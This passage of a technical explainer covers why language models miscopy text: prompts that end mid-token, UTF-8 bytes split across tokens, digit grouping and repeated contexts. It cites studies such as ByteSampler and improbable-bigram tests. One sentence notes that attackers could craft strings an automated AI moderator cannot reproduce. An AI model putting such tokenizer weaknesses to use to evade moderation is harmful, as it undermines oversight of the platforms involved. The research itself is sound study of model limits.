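| What the copy needs next | "ing" |

Suppose the source splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", but the copy starts with "Th". The induction head can't match "Th" to an earlier "Th", because the source doesn't contain that token. If "Th" resembles "T" closely enough for the head to match them, the head promotes "hing", and the copy becomes "Thhing". The correct next token, "ing", isn't in the source either, so no head can copy it from there. To write it, the model has to use what it has learned about the letters inside "T", "hing" and "Th".

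Even if the model writes "ing", the mismatch can also disrupt the next step, in which the induction head must find what follows "ing" in the source. It may find no match, or it may find an "ing" that belongs to another word, which would cause a position error.

A leading space creates a milder version of the problem. If the source has " the" and the copy starts right after a quotation mark, the head promotes " the", which would put an unwanted space after the quotation mark. Models usually still copy common words correctly, probably because " the" and "the" have similar vectors, so promoting one also promotes the other. The heads Feucht and colleagues identified that copy English words as whole units may also help. Neither is likely to help much with a random string, which has no familiar variant and no meaning.

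### Prompts that end inside a token

A prompt that stops in the middle of a token can make the right continuation improbable even when there is nothing to copy. Hayase, Liu and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2026) and demonstrate it with OLMo2-1B. The tokenizer cuts the prompt "Hello wor" into "Hello" (token ID 9906) and " wor" (4191). To complete "world", the model would have to write "ld" (509), but it gives that token a probability of only about 0.05%. Its most probable continuation is "l" followed by a comma, which makes "Hello worl,".

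If the prompt is just "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 3%, about 60 times the probability it gives the intended completion when the prompt includes the next three letters.

This happens because the tokenizer always turns " world" into one token. The tokenized training data contains " wor" only where the next letters aren't "ld", so the model learns that " wor" is not the start of " world". Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, prove this using a language of two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of "AA", "A" and "B". The tokenizer joins A's in pairs from the left, so a single "A" is left over only when the next letter is B.

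Suppose a fair coin decides whether each letter is A or B, so an A is followed by another A half of the time. But a perfectly trained model that receives the token "A" predicts B with certainty, because B always follows that token in its training data. More data can't correct this, because it will never contain the token "A" followed by another "A".

For BPE, a sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighboring tokens in it is canonical. So if the two tokens where the prompt meets the answer form a non-canonical pair, training can't have included the full sequence, however ordinary the rest of the text is.

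### Copies that start in the middle of a token

In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on copying directly. They asked a model to repeat a sentence or a piece of code, and they supplied the beginning of the copy. The supplied text always ended at a natural boundary, such as the end of a word or a punctuation mark, but that boundary fell inside one of the source's tokens. As a control, they shortened the supplied text to the nearest token boundary. They counted an answer as correct if it started with the rest of the interrupted token or, in the control, with the whole token.

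| Model | Material | Copy resumes at a token boundary | Copy resumes inside a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% |
| Hunyuan-4B | Chinese | 94.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | German | 89.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 88.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | German | 96.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Code | 88.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Code | 99.6% | 4.0% |

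These drops are very large for a task whose answer is already in the prompt. They cover only the next few characters, so the share of complete sentences copied correctly could be even lower. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned the token patterns their tokenizer produces more thoroughly, and so assign the correct continuation a lower probability.

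The wrong answers often added a space, skipped a character or used a different expression with the same meaning. In one Chinese example, the source contained "is a" (是一个) as a single token, and the supplied copy stopped after "is" (是). Qwen3-32B left out "a" and continued with the next word, 群岛 ("archipelago"). An induction head would cause this error if it matched "is" with "is a" and promoted the token after "is a". In a German example, the source had "Steinstufen" (stone steps), but the model completed the word as "Steinplatten" (stone slabs), which looks more like a guess at a plausible compound.

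The control shows that these models could read the source and find their place in it, so the errors look mainly like writing failures, in which the right token scores too low because of the token before it. The Chinese example may also be a position error. The experiment measured only the models' output, so it can't show how much the induction head contributes. The effect doesn't require an induction head, though, because "ld" also scores low after "Hello wor", a prompt with nothing to copy.

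Every prompt in the test ended inside a token, so the results don't measure how often users encounter the problem. Xu and colleagues estimated this separately by counting how many natural boundaries fall inside a token. Across seven tokenizers, 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese and 3% to 38% in German fell inside a token. In code, at least half of the punctuation marks ended inside a token with every tokenizer except Gemma's, where 16% to 33% did. English prompts are usually safe if they end with a complete word and no space, because most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it.

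Chatbots mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the answer, so the model starts its copy at a token boundary. The problem matters more for code editors that complete a half-typed line and for programs that write the start of the model's answer. Repetition tests that supply the answer's opening quotation mark, as GlitchMiner does, could also give distorted results if the tokenizer merges quotation marks with the text after them.

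### Calculating probabilities for text instead of tokens

The simplest remedy, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a replacement that starts with the removed text. For "Hello wor", it removes " wor" and allows any token that starts with those characters, including " world".

Token healing can miss some token sequences that match the prompt. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "yummy", which its example tokenizer cuts into "yum" and "my". Token healing removes "my" and finds the tokens "my" and "myu". It doesn't find the sequence "yum", "m", "yum", which also begins with "yummy".

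Exact methods consider every canonical token sequence whose text begins with the prompt. They add up the probabilities of these sequences and calculate what share of the total continues in a given way:

P(continuation given prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + continuation) / P(text begins with prompt)

OLMo2 gives " world" a 3% probability after "Hello". If only three other tokens began with " wor": " work" with 0.6%, " worry" with 0.3% and " wor" itself with 0.1%, the total would be 4%, and the probability that "ld" comes next would be 3/4, or 75%. With the usual tokenization of the prompt, the probability of "ld" was 0.05%.

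The number of token sequences that match a prompt can grow exponentially with its length, so practical methods need to avoid checking them all. Phan and colleagues search backward from the end of the prompt. They choose a possible last token, tokenize everything before it in the normal way, and keep the combination only if it is canonical. ByteSampler, a program by Hayase and colleagues, stores the possible sequences as a tree. The sequences differ only near the end of the prompt, so only a small part of the tree has branches. The program prunes these branches by checking pairs of neighboring tokens.

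Xu and colleagues tried both token healing and ByteSampler on Qwen3-32B in their copying test:

| How the copy resumes | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a token, no remedy | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At the previous token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |

ByteSampler did better than the control because it still uses the text between the token boundary and the end of the prompt, which helps identify the right continuation. ByteSampler leaves the model's weights unchanged, so these results are strong evidence that the forced boundary caused the errors.

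The gap between the remedies is wider when the prompt can stop anywhere. Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random characters and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. It was right 29% of the time without a remedy, 72% with token healing and 82% with ByteSampler. Backing up two tokens instead of one raised token healing's accuracy to 76%, but backing up four gave only 75%. They think this is because the model often rebuilds the removed text from non-canonical tokens.

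The amount of extra computation depends on how long the model works with bytes. A program that only corrects the end of the prompt can return to ordinary tokens once it has chosen one of the possible sequences. For prompts of 100 characters, which normally take 23.5 tokens, ByteSampler added an average of 0.7 tokens of computation this way. Phan and colleagues' method added 49 tokens, or 2 if it stored and reused earlier results. An older exact method would have needed about 10³⁰ tokens.

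Generating the whole answer byte by byte takes much more computation, because one token usually contains several bytes and the program has to recalculate the probabilities for each byte. Phan and colleagues also report that their implementation uses a lot of memory. Both methods need the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so a user who receives only text from a company's servers can't use them.

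Vieira and colleagues developed methods that force a model to write only canonical sequences, which improves its predictions of ordinary text. Under such a rule, though, the model couldn't write "ld" after "Hello wor", because the resulting sequence wouldn't be canonical. These methods also don't repair under-trained tokens. If a string's canonical sequence includes a token that the model can hardly write, the string's total probability stays low, because no other sequence counts toward it.

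Developers could also change the training. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks so the model would see the pieces separately, but they didn't publish a comparison showing how much this helps.

### When the source has unusual tokens

Models cope much better with non-canonical tokens that they only have to read. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, school mathematics and reading comprehension. They changed the tokens of each question, but not its text, in two ways. Random segmentation splits the canonical tokens further, with every possible split equally likely. Character segmentation gives every character its own token. The models could write their answers in normal tokens, and generally did.

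This table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Random segmentation | Character segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted figures of 93.4% and 90.8% therefore come from the best of the three models. Scores generally fell further as the pieces got smaller. The drop also varied between benchmarks. When the text was split into single characters, Qwen lost 3.6 points on easy science questions but 26.6 on a test of what pronouns refer to.

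These percentages can make the models look more robust than they are, because a model that guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right. With single-character tokens, OLMo's score on the easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4%. That counts as keeping 43% of its performance, although guessing among four options would give 25%. On Winogrande, where guessing between two options would give 50%, Qwen scored 46% even with normal tokens, so the share it kept there means little.

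Finer segmentation sometimes helped. When Llama received text as single characters, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Single characters give the model direct access to letters that are hidden inside longer tokens. But the same change lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, a benchmark that includes exercises in rearranging and replacing letters.

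None of these benchmark scores measures exact copying, in which a single wrong letter is an error. A model can misread a letter in a question about photosynthesis and still choose the right answer.

### Imitating misspellings that aren't there

Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, respond very differently to text in single-character tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 questions in this form and got answers such as "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words in the answers were among the 10,000 most common English words. The answers sometimes fitted the question, so the models had extracted at least part of its meaning.

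Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and answers. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways. A normally fine-tuned version scored 0.79 on the measure of common words. When they removed the markers that separate the instruction from the answer, the score fell to 0.07. When they kept the markers but placed them around two halves of one continuous text, the model scored 0.18. The model apparently needs to learn that the answer is a separate turn and doesn't have to continue the style of the prompt.

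Their explanation is that both kinds of model recognize the words but treat the unusual tokens as misspellings. A base model continues the text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when the question is full of errors.

They checked this with two tests on Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model saw a misspelled word in normal tokens and a correctly spelled word split into characters, and had to choose which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the explanation, but a model that was bad at the task would get a similar score. Results for the same words in normal tokens would help rule that out.

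Zheng and colleagues come closest to measuring copying in their other test. They split single words into characters and had each model repeat the words. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so the base model's strange answers can't come mainly from a failure to recognize words.

However, the instruction was to repeat each word "while correcting any typos", and the 500 words came from a list of common English words. A model could therefore succeed by recognizing a familiar word and writing its usual spelling, without copying the letters. With an unusual spelling, the same behavior would produce a copy error. The test also lacks a score for the same words in canonical tokens, so it doesn't show how many of the 8% to 9% of failures came from the segmentation. A better test of copying would ask for exact copies of random strings, each given in both canonical and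 non-canonical tokens.

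## Characters split into bytes, and scripts split into many tokens

A token can be smaller than a character. Computers store text as bytes, and most characters outside the English alphabet take two, three or four of them. If the tokenizer puts these bytes into different tokens, the model has to get several tokens right to copy one character.

### How UTF-8 stores a character

UTF-8 is the standard way to turn characters into bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.5% of websites use it. Unicode assigns each character a number, which UTF-8 encodes in one to four bytes. Programmers write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF.

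The character 語 ("language") has the number 8A9E, or 1000101010011110 in binary. UTF-8 divides these 16 bits among three bytes:

| Byte | Fixed bits | Bits from the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1110 | 1000 | E8 |
| Second | 10 | 101010 | AA |
| Third | 10 | 011110 | 9E |

The 1110 at the start means that the character has three bytes, and the 10 marks each byte that continues a character. Changing the last byte from 9E to 9D gives 誝, a much rarer character with the same left half. 64 characters begin with E8 AA, so a copy with a wrong last byte can still contain a valid character, and a reader might not notice the error. If the bytes don't fit the pattern, for example because a letter follows E8 AA, most software displays a replacement character (�).

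### Byte fallback and byte-level BPE

Tokenizers use bytes in two ways. With byte fallback, ordinary tokens contain only whole characters, and the vocabulary has a separate token for each byte. The tokenizer uses the byte tokens only when a character has no token of its own. For example, Gemma 3 has no token for ꙮ, a letter found in a single 15th-century manuscript, so it encodes the letter as three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE. Llama 2 and the earlier Gemma models also use byte fallback.

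Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent pairs, ignoring character boundaries. A token can therefore consist of a whole character followed by part of the next one. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3 use this method. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing a token that isn't valid UTF-8 can produce invalid text. Their result applies to both methods.

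Both methods should be able to represent any string, but some tokenizers can't. *TokEval* (2026) describes three tokenizers trained on English text that lack some byte values, because the training software included only bytes that occurred in its sample. Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer library also leaves byte fallback off by default. If a character has no token and its bytes have none either, the software has to stop, drop the character or replace it. If the character is dropped or replaced, the model never receives the original, so no amount of training would let it copy the character exactly.

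### More steps per character

If each character takes three tokens instead of one, a text of 1,000 characters takes 3,000 steps to copy. If each step has an independent one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a perfect copy falls from 90% to 74%. But the later bytes of a character may be easier to predict than the first, which would make the drop smaller.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly direct test in *One Byte, One Token*. They cut Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping the 256 single bytes and some special and spare entries, then trained the model further on Chinese and English. The original tokenizer keeps 99.4% of the characters in Chinese text whole, while the new model needs at least three steps for each character.

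Both models were asked to recite 12,126 Chinese characters in groups of 20, first in dictionary order and then shuffled. Across both orders, the original model got three of the 24,252 characters wrong and the byte model got one wrong. Tripling the number of steps evidently doesn't necessarily make copying worse.

The test was easy in some ways. The characters came from the dictionary used to train the byte model, the groups were short, and a filter blocked invalid UTF-8. The byte model was also trained to write common characters one byte at a time. An ordinary model uses its byte tokens much less, so it may still miscopy a rare character through byte fallback.

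### First bytes shared by a whole script

In UTF-8, every character in the main Unicode block for Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Sanskrit, begins with the bytes E0 A4 or E0 A5, and every Thai character begins with E0 B8 or E0 B9. If the tokenizer separates these shared bytes from each character's last byte, the same token recurs throughout the text.

Firestone and colleagues show how OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer cuts the Sanskrit phrase अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni"). It turns nine Unicode characters into twelve tokens, and three of these tokens are E0 A4:

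| Token before E0 A4 | Token after E0 A4 | Character completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | अ |
| 85 | 97 | ग |
| E0 A5 80 | B3 | ळ |

Suppose a model is copying this phrase and has just written the second E0 A4. An induction head that matches only the latest token has three matches in the source, followed by 85, 97 or B3, and nothing to distinguish them. Here, also matching the preceding token, 85, identifies the right one. In a longer text, अ may occur many times before different characters, so the head needs to match a longer context. Copying from the wrong occurrence produces a position error.

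This is an argument rather than a measured effect, because Firestone and colleagues didn't test copying. A model can also learn to match more than one token of context. The converted Qwen model copied nearly all the Chinese characters, which also share first bytes, and this is evidence against a large effect. Its one error replaced 欽 with a similar character from earlier in the same group, which could be a position error. But the original model also confused similar characters, and a single mistake isn't enough to show where the model attended. A better test would give one model the same Devanagari text in whole characters and in split ones, and check where its induction heads attend when it makes a mistake.

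### Tokens that need the right neighbor

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that splitting characters causes copy errors, in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. They studied tokens that contain only some of a character's UTF-8 bytes, including those that also contain whole characters. These tokens make up about 1% of the vocabulary in each of the five models they tested, from 1,222 in Exaone 3.0 to 2,956 in Command R.

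The Japanese and Chinese characters in "サーミ能" provide an example. One token contains サー and the first two bytes of ミ, E3 83. The next contains the last byte of ミ, 9F, and the whole of 能. The bytes E3 83 can begin dozens of characters, so the first token doesn't identify its last character without the second. Jang and colleagues suspected that such tokens depend too heavily on familiar neighbors. To test this, they constructed what they call improbable bigrams, pairs of partial tokens that fit together but are unlikely to have met in training:

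1. Sort the partial tokens by whether they begin or end with leftover bytes, and by how many bytes they need to complete a character.
2. Join tokens that complete each other.
3. Decode the pair into text and tokenize it again, keeping only pairs that come back as the same two tokens.
4. Prefer pairs whose text mixes scripts, because such text is probably rare in training data.

To keep under-trained tokens out of the test, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only tokens from the better-trained half. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with similar ranks.

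Four prompts led the models to repeat each phrase. One asked the model to repeat the phrase exactly, two asked what it meant, and the fourth used it in a task about usernames. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model miscopied it in response to all four, so the failure rate for a single prompt could be higher.

They also gave the models the improbable phrases in different tokens, cutting them so that no token crossed a character boundary. The phrase above became サー, ミ and 能. This table shows the share of phrases that each model failed to copy:

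| Model | Pairs of complete tokens | Improbable bigrams | Same text as the bigrams, characters kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

Each figure is based on 100 phrases, except for Mistral Nemo, which had 71.

The last column matters most because its letters are the same as in the bigrams. Four of the five models did much better with the alternative tokens, even though these should make the task harder, since the tokenizer would never produce that sequence and the model has more tokens to recall. Unfamiliar characters therefore can't explain most of the failures in Llama, Qwen and Mistral Nemo. They may explain more of the failures in Exaone, which still failed on half of the phrases.

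Command R is an exception. Jang and colleagues suggest that its vocabulary, about twice the size of the other models' vocabularies, may have affected how well its tokens were trained, but they couldn't confirm this. The languages the phrases came from didn't explain the exception either.

The experiment doesn't distinguish reading failures from writing failures. A model that had identified the characters in サーミ能 could in principle have written them as サー, ミ and 能. Its failure to do so might mean that it never identified ミ. The failure might instead be in writing, because an induction head would promote the partial tokens from the source, and those may score too low next to an unfamiliar neighbor. A multiple-choice question about the middle character would help tell the two apart.

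These are also deliberately strange strings, so the percentages don't measure how often users will encounter the problem. An attacker could still exploit them, for example by choosing a username that an automated moderator can't write. Jang and colleagues first published the results in October 2024, and all five models date from that year.

### Mistakes when writing one byte at a time

Zhang and colleagues had both models pick the most probable token at every step in the character test. Sampling, which picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, causes more trouble for a byte model because each character requires several picks. The superscript ² is encoded as C2 B2 and the pound sign £ as C2 A3, so one wrong pick after C2 can turn one into the other. In their samples, a superscript became a currency symbol.

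(They also report that × became a geometric shape with the same first byte. That can't be the usual ×, which begins with C3, because Unicode's geometric shapes begin with E2. They may have meant another cross-shaped symbol.)

A filter that allows only continuation bytes after a first byte can prevent invalid bytes, but it can't stop the model from writing £ in place of ², because both are valid. A filter can also introduce errors. In an earlier version of the model, the filter ran one token behind the output. Just after the model wrote the first byte of a character, the filter treated the character as finished and blocked every byte that could continue it. The output was almost entirely replacement characters, and Zhang and colleagues thought for a time that the model hadn't learned to write Chinese.

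Similar errors can occur with ordinary models when a program displays text as the model writes it. In the Sanskrit phrase above, the fifth token ends with the first two bytes of न, and the sixth contains its last byte. A program that decodes the first five tokens separately from the other seven will lose न, even if the model copied every token correctly. According to Firestone and colleagues, several popular programs for running language models had such bugs. A repetition test should therefore compare the complete output, decoded all at once.

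Programs that restrict a model's output to a fixed format can also fail on split characters. One such program, SynCode, crashed in all 100 trials when a model had to write an emoji. After its developers changed it to check bytes instead of characters, it never crashed, and the model chose the right emoji 62% of the time.

Byte models can also get stuck in loops. In a test of an earlier model that Zhang and colleagues had converted, 34 of 198 answers ran to the length limit without a conclusion, while the original model completed all of its answers. About half of the 34 repeated the same bytes, and in the others the model kept reconsidering the question. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loops to long series of nearly certain predictions, which keep the model in a cycle if it always picks the most probable byte. The usual remedy, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, doesn't work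 with 256 bytes, because almost all the common ones appear within a few words. None of the recitations of Chinese characters reached the limit, so the problem mainly affects longer answers.

### Differences between languages

English speakers have some protection from these problems because English letters take one byte each and common English words usually have their own tokens. *Broken Tokens?* found that models could mostly read English in unusual tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test on 27 languages, including English, Hindi, Thai, Arabic and Swahili. They used six sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and reading comprehension, and measured how much of its normal score each model lost:

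| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama lost about twice as much as it had in the English tests, though the questions were different. In a separate test of matching translated sentences, Thai was the most sensitive language in all three models, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally less affected.

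Longer token sequences are one possible cause. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi looked at science questions whose new token sequences were at most 5% longer than the normal ones. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, so length can't be the whole explanation. In English, French and Chinese, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Where the text is split seems to matter much more in some languages than in others.

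Ghosh and Jyothi tested, in four languages, whether questions with more tokens per word were harder to answer in unusual tokens, taking into account whether the model could answer them normally. One extra token per word cut the odds of a correct answer by an estimated two thirds or so in English, 62% in Chinese, and only about 13% in Basque and Italian. The Chinese figure is hard to compare with the others because Chinese has no spaces between words. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that languages whose words are normally split into more tokens are more sensitive to unusual tokenization, but these figures don't show that because they compare questions within a language.

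The most heavily split languages don't follow a simple rule either. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main analysis, including Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Armenian, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost as finely as it can. They reported seven of them separately. Four are shown here, with the percentage of science questions answered correctly:

| Language | Qwen3-8B: normal | Qwen3-8B: single characters | Gemma-3-12B: normal | Gemma-3-12B: single characters |
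|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Gujarati | 54.3% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| Kannada | 47.4% | 43.8% | 56.7% | 39.6% |
| Telugu | 42.7% | 42.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |

Qwen's performance drops only slightly because its normal tokens can hardly be split further. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 possible tokenizations in Qwen's vocabulary, compared with about 10⁶⁰ in Gemma's. A small drop in this test can therefore mean that the normal tokens were already very short, not that the model handles the language well.

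None of Ghosh and Jyothi's tasks asked for an exact copy, and there is little direct evidence on copying in these scripts. Zhang and colleagues had the original and byte versions of Qwen3.8-27B copy one sentence in each of 22 languages, including Thai and several Indian languages. The byte model copied all 22 correctly, with and without a reasoning step. The original model also copied them all correctly without reasoning, but with reasoning it repeated tone marks in the Thai sentence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the way its tokenizer splits Thai, though they didn't test that explanation.

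The byte model could still copy sentences in these languages, even though it had lost much of its ability to use many of them after further training on only Chinese and English. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". One would expect copying to survive this loss if induction heads did the copying.

The test used only one sentence per language, so it could easily miss occasional errors. A model that miscopied one sentence in eight would have about a 5% chance of getting all 22 right. The comparison also treated different encodings of the same accented letter as equal, which made it slightly more lenient than a byte-by-byte comparison. Long passages in Devanagari, Thai and Amharic, including names and random strings, would be a much harder test.

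## Copying long numbers, hashes and random identifiers

Language models miscopy long numbers, hashes and random identifiers because the tokens are in random order. A model can't predict the next token from grammar or meaning, so it has to retrieve every token from exactly the right place in the source. The tokens themselves are mostly short runs of digits and letters that are common in training data, so a model can usually read and write each one, unlike " SolidGoldMagikarp".

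### How tokenizers cut digits

Most tokenizers cut numbers in one of three ways:

| Method | What 2718281 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 2, 7, 1, 8, 2, 8, 1 | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 |
| Groups of up to three, from the left | 271, 828, 1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4 |
| Ordinary BPE merges | Depends on which digit strings have tokens | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |

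Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that ordinary BPE splits numbers irregularly. In GPT-3's vocabulary, only some three-digit strings have their own token, so numbers of the same length can split in different places. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight models and newer Llama versions also have tokens for all these strings.

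Models in the same family can split numbers into tokens differently. Llama switched from single digits to groups of three digits with Llama 3. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) found groups of three in Phi-4, while the Phi model in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses one token per digit.

The tokenization method determines how many steps a copy takes. Copying 300 digits takes 300 steps with single-digit tokens and 100 with three-digit tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes the trade-off for addition, where a model with three-digit tokens must work out three digits of the answer in one step. Handling three digits at once should matter less in copying, because the model only has to retrieve the token.

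Grouping from the left makes the tokens depend on how a number is written. 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, while 8,302,080 becomes 8, 302 and 080, plus two commas. The two versions share no digit tokens, so if a model adds commas to its copy, its induction heads can't simply promote the tokens in the source. A decimal point restarts the grouping. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, whose decimals become 828, 459 and 045.

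When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits from the right raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. For exact copying, however, the direction of grouping should hardly matter as long as the source and the copy have the same format.

Models can also convert numbers between formats. Singh and Strouse had a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 add commas to the numbers in addition problems before solving them. It solved up to 97.8% of problems that already had commas and nearly as many when it had to add them itself, so it must have rewritten most of the seven- to nine-digit numbers correctly. When Singh and Strouse put separators in unusual places, as in 830,208,0, the model sometimes added zeros to the end of a number. They saw this in only a few examples, but it suggests that a model may change a number to fit a more familiar format.

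### How tokenizers cut hashes and UUIDs

A UUID is a 128-bit identifier, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. Many tokenizers never merge letters with digits, so they split a hexadecimal string wherever one changes to the other. A tokenizer that also groups up to three digits would split 3fa85f64 into 3, fa, 85, f and 64, if "fa" has its own token. Changing one character can move several boundaries. Replacing the second f with a 5 gives 3, fa, 855 and 64.

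The number of tokens in a string also varies between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers and found that characters per token differed by 100% for the digits of pi and by roughly 20% to 50% for most other kinds of text, including UUIDs. The same UUID can therefore take noticeably more steps to copy in one model than in another.

### Nothing to correct a slip

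When a model copies ordinary text, it can often make up for weak retrieval by predicting the next word. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) reports that Pythia models copied text less accurately after its words were shuffled. The words were the same, so the models seem to have used word order as well as retrieval.

The digits of a random number have no predictable order. Until the model retrieves the next token from the source, all 1,000 possible three-digit tokens are equally likely, however many digits it has already copied. Haque and colleagues likewise note that in their lists of decimals, the digits around a wrong digit don't help the model recover the right one.

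A model's expectations about digits might also cause copying errors. *Benford's Curse* argues that digits are unevenly distributed in training data, since many real-world numbers start with a small digit, and connects this to a bias in the numbers that models write. If attention retrieves only a weak signal, such a bias might lead the model to write a more common digit instead, which would produce isolated errors. This is a guess, because the evidence concerns digit bias in general and not exact copying.

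### Why the context must be unique

In the "lowest" example, the induction head only had to match a single token because no token occurred twice. Digits in a long random number often repeat, so attention can land on the wrong occurrence and cause the model to drop or repeat a stretch of digits. Suppose a model with single-digit tokens is copying 471937152 and has written 471. The pair 71 occurs twice in the source, followed first by 9 and later by 5. If attention lands on the later pair, the copy becomes 47152, with four digits missing. If the model reaches the later pair and attention lands on the earlier one, it writes 9371 a second time.

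Jelassi and colleagues describe a copying rule that takes the last n tokens of the unfinished copy, finds the same n tokens in the source, and outputs the token that follows them there. The rule copies a string perfectly if no sequence of n tokens occurs in it twice. They prove that for any n, some two-layer transformer can copy with an error rate below the probability of such a repeat. The width it needs grows only with n log D, where D is the number of different tokens the string can contain.

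For a random string of L tokens, Jelassi and colleagues give this bound:

P(a sequence of n tokens repeats) < L² / Dⁿ

The expected number of repeats is easy to calculate more exactly. The string contains m = L − n + 1 sequences of length n, which form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/Dⁿ:

expected repeats = m(m − 1) / (2Dⁿ)

For 300 random digits, this gives:

| Digits per token | Context the model matches | Expected repeats |
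|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 token | 4.95 |
| 3 | 2 tokens | 0.0049 |
| 1 | 1 token | 4,485 |
| 1 | 3 tokens | 44 |
| 1 | 5 tokens | 0.44 |
| 1 | 6 tokens | 0.043 |
| 1 | 7 tokens | 0.0043 |

A random 300-digit string splits into 100 three-digit tokens, and there is about a 99% chance that at least one token occurs more than once. The chance that a pair of neighboring tokens repeats is only about 0.5%, so matching two tokens is nearly always enough to find the right place to copy from.

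With single-digit tokens, the model has to match seven digits to bring the expected number of repeats below 0.01. Six single-digit tokens are about nine times as likely to repeat as two three-digit tokens, because a sequence of single-digit tokens can start at any digit, while a three-digit token can start only at every third digit.

A trained model may match too few preceding tokens to find its place in a string. Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters, then tested it on strings that contained the same short sequence twice. Accuracy stayed about the same when the repeated sequence had up to four letters and began to fall at five, which suggests that the model matched about five letters. If a model could match only five single digits, roughly one in three random 300-digit numbers would contain a five-digit sequence that appears more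 than once with different digits after it.

Larger models may well match longer contexts. Jelassi's model trained on strings of at most 50 letters, in which a five-letter sequence almost never occurs twice, so it gained little from learning longer matches. A repeated context doesn't always cause an error, because the token that follows may be the same in both places, or the model may have information about its position in the source. But if the whole string repeats one character, matching the context can't help.

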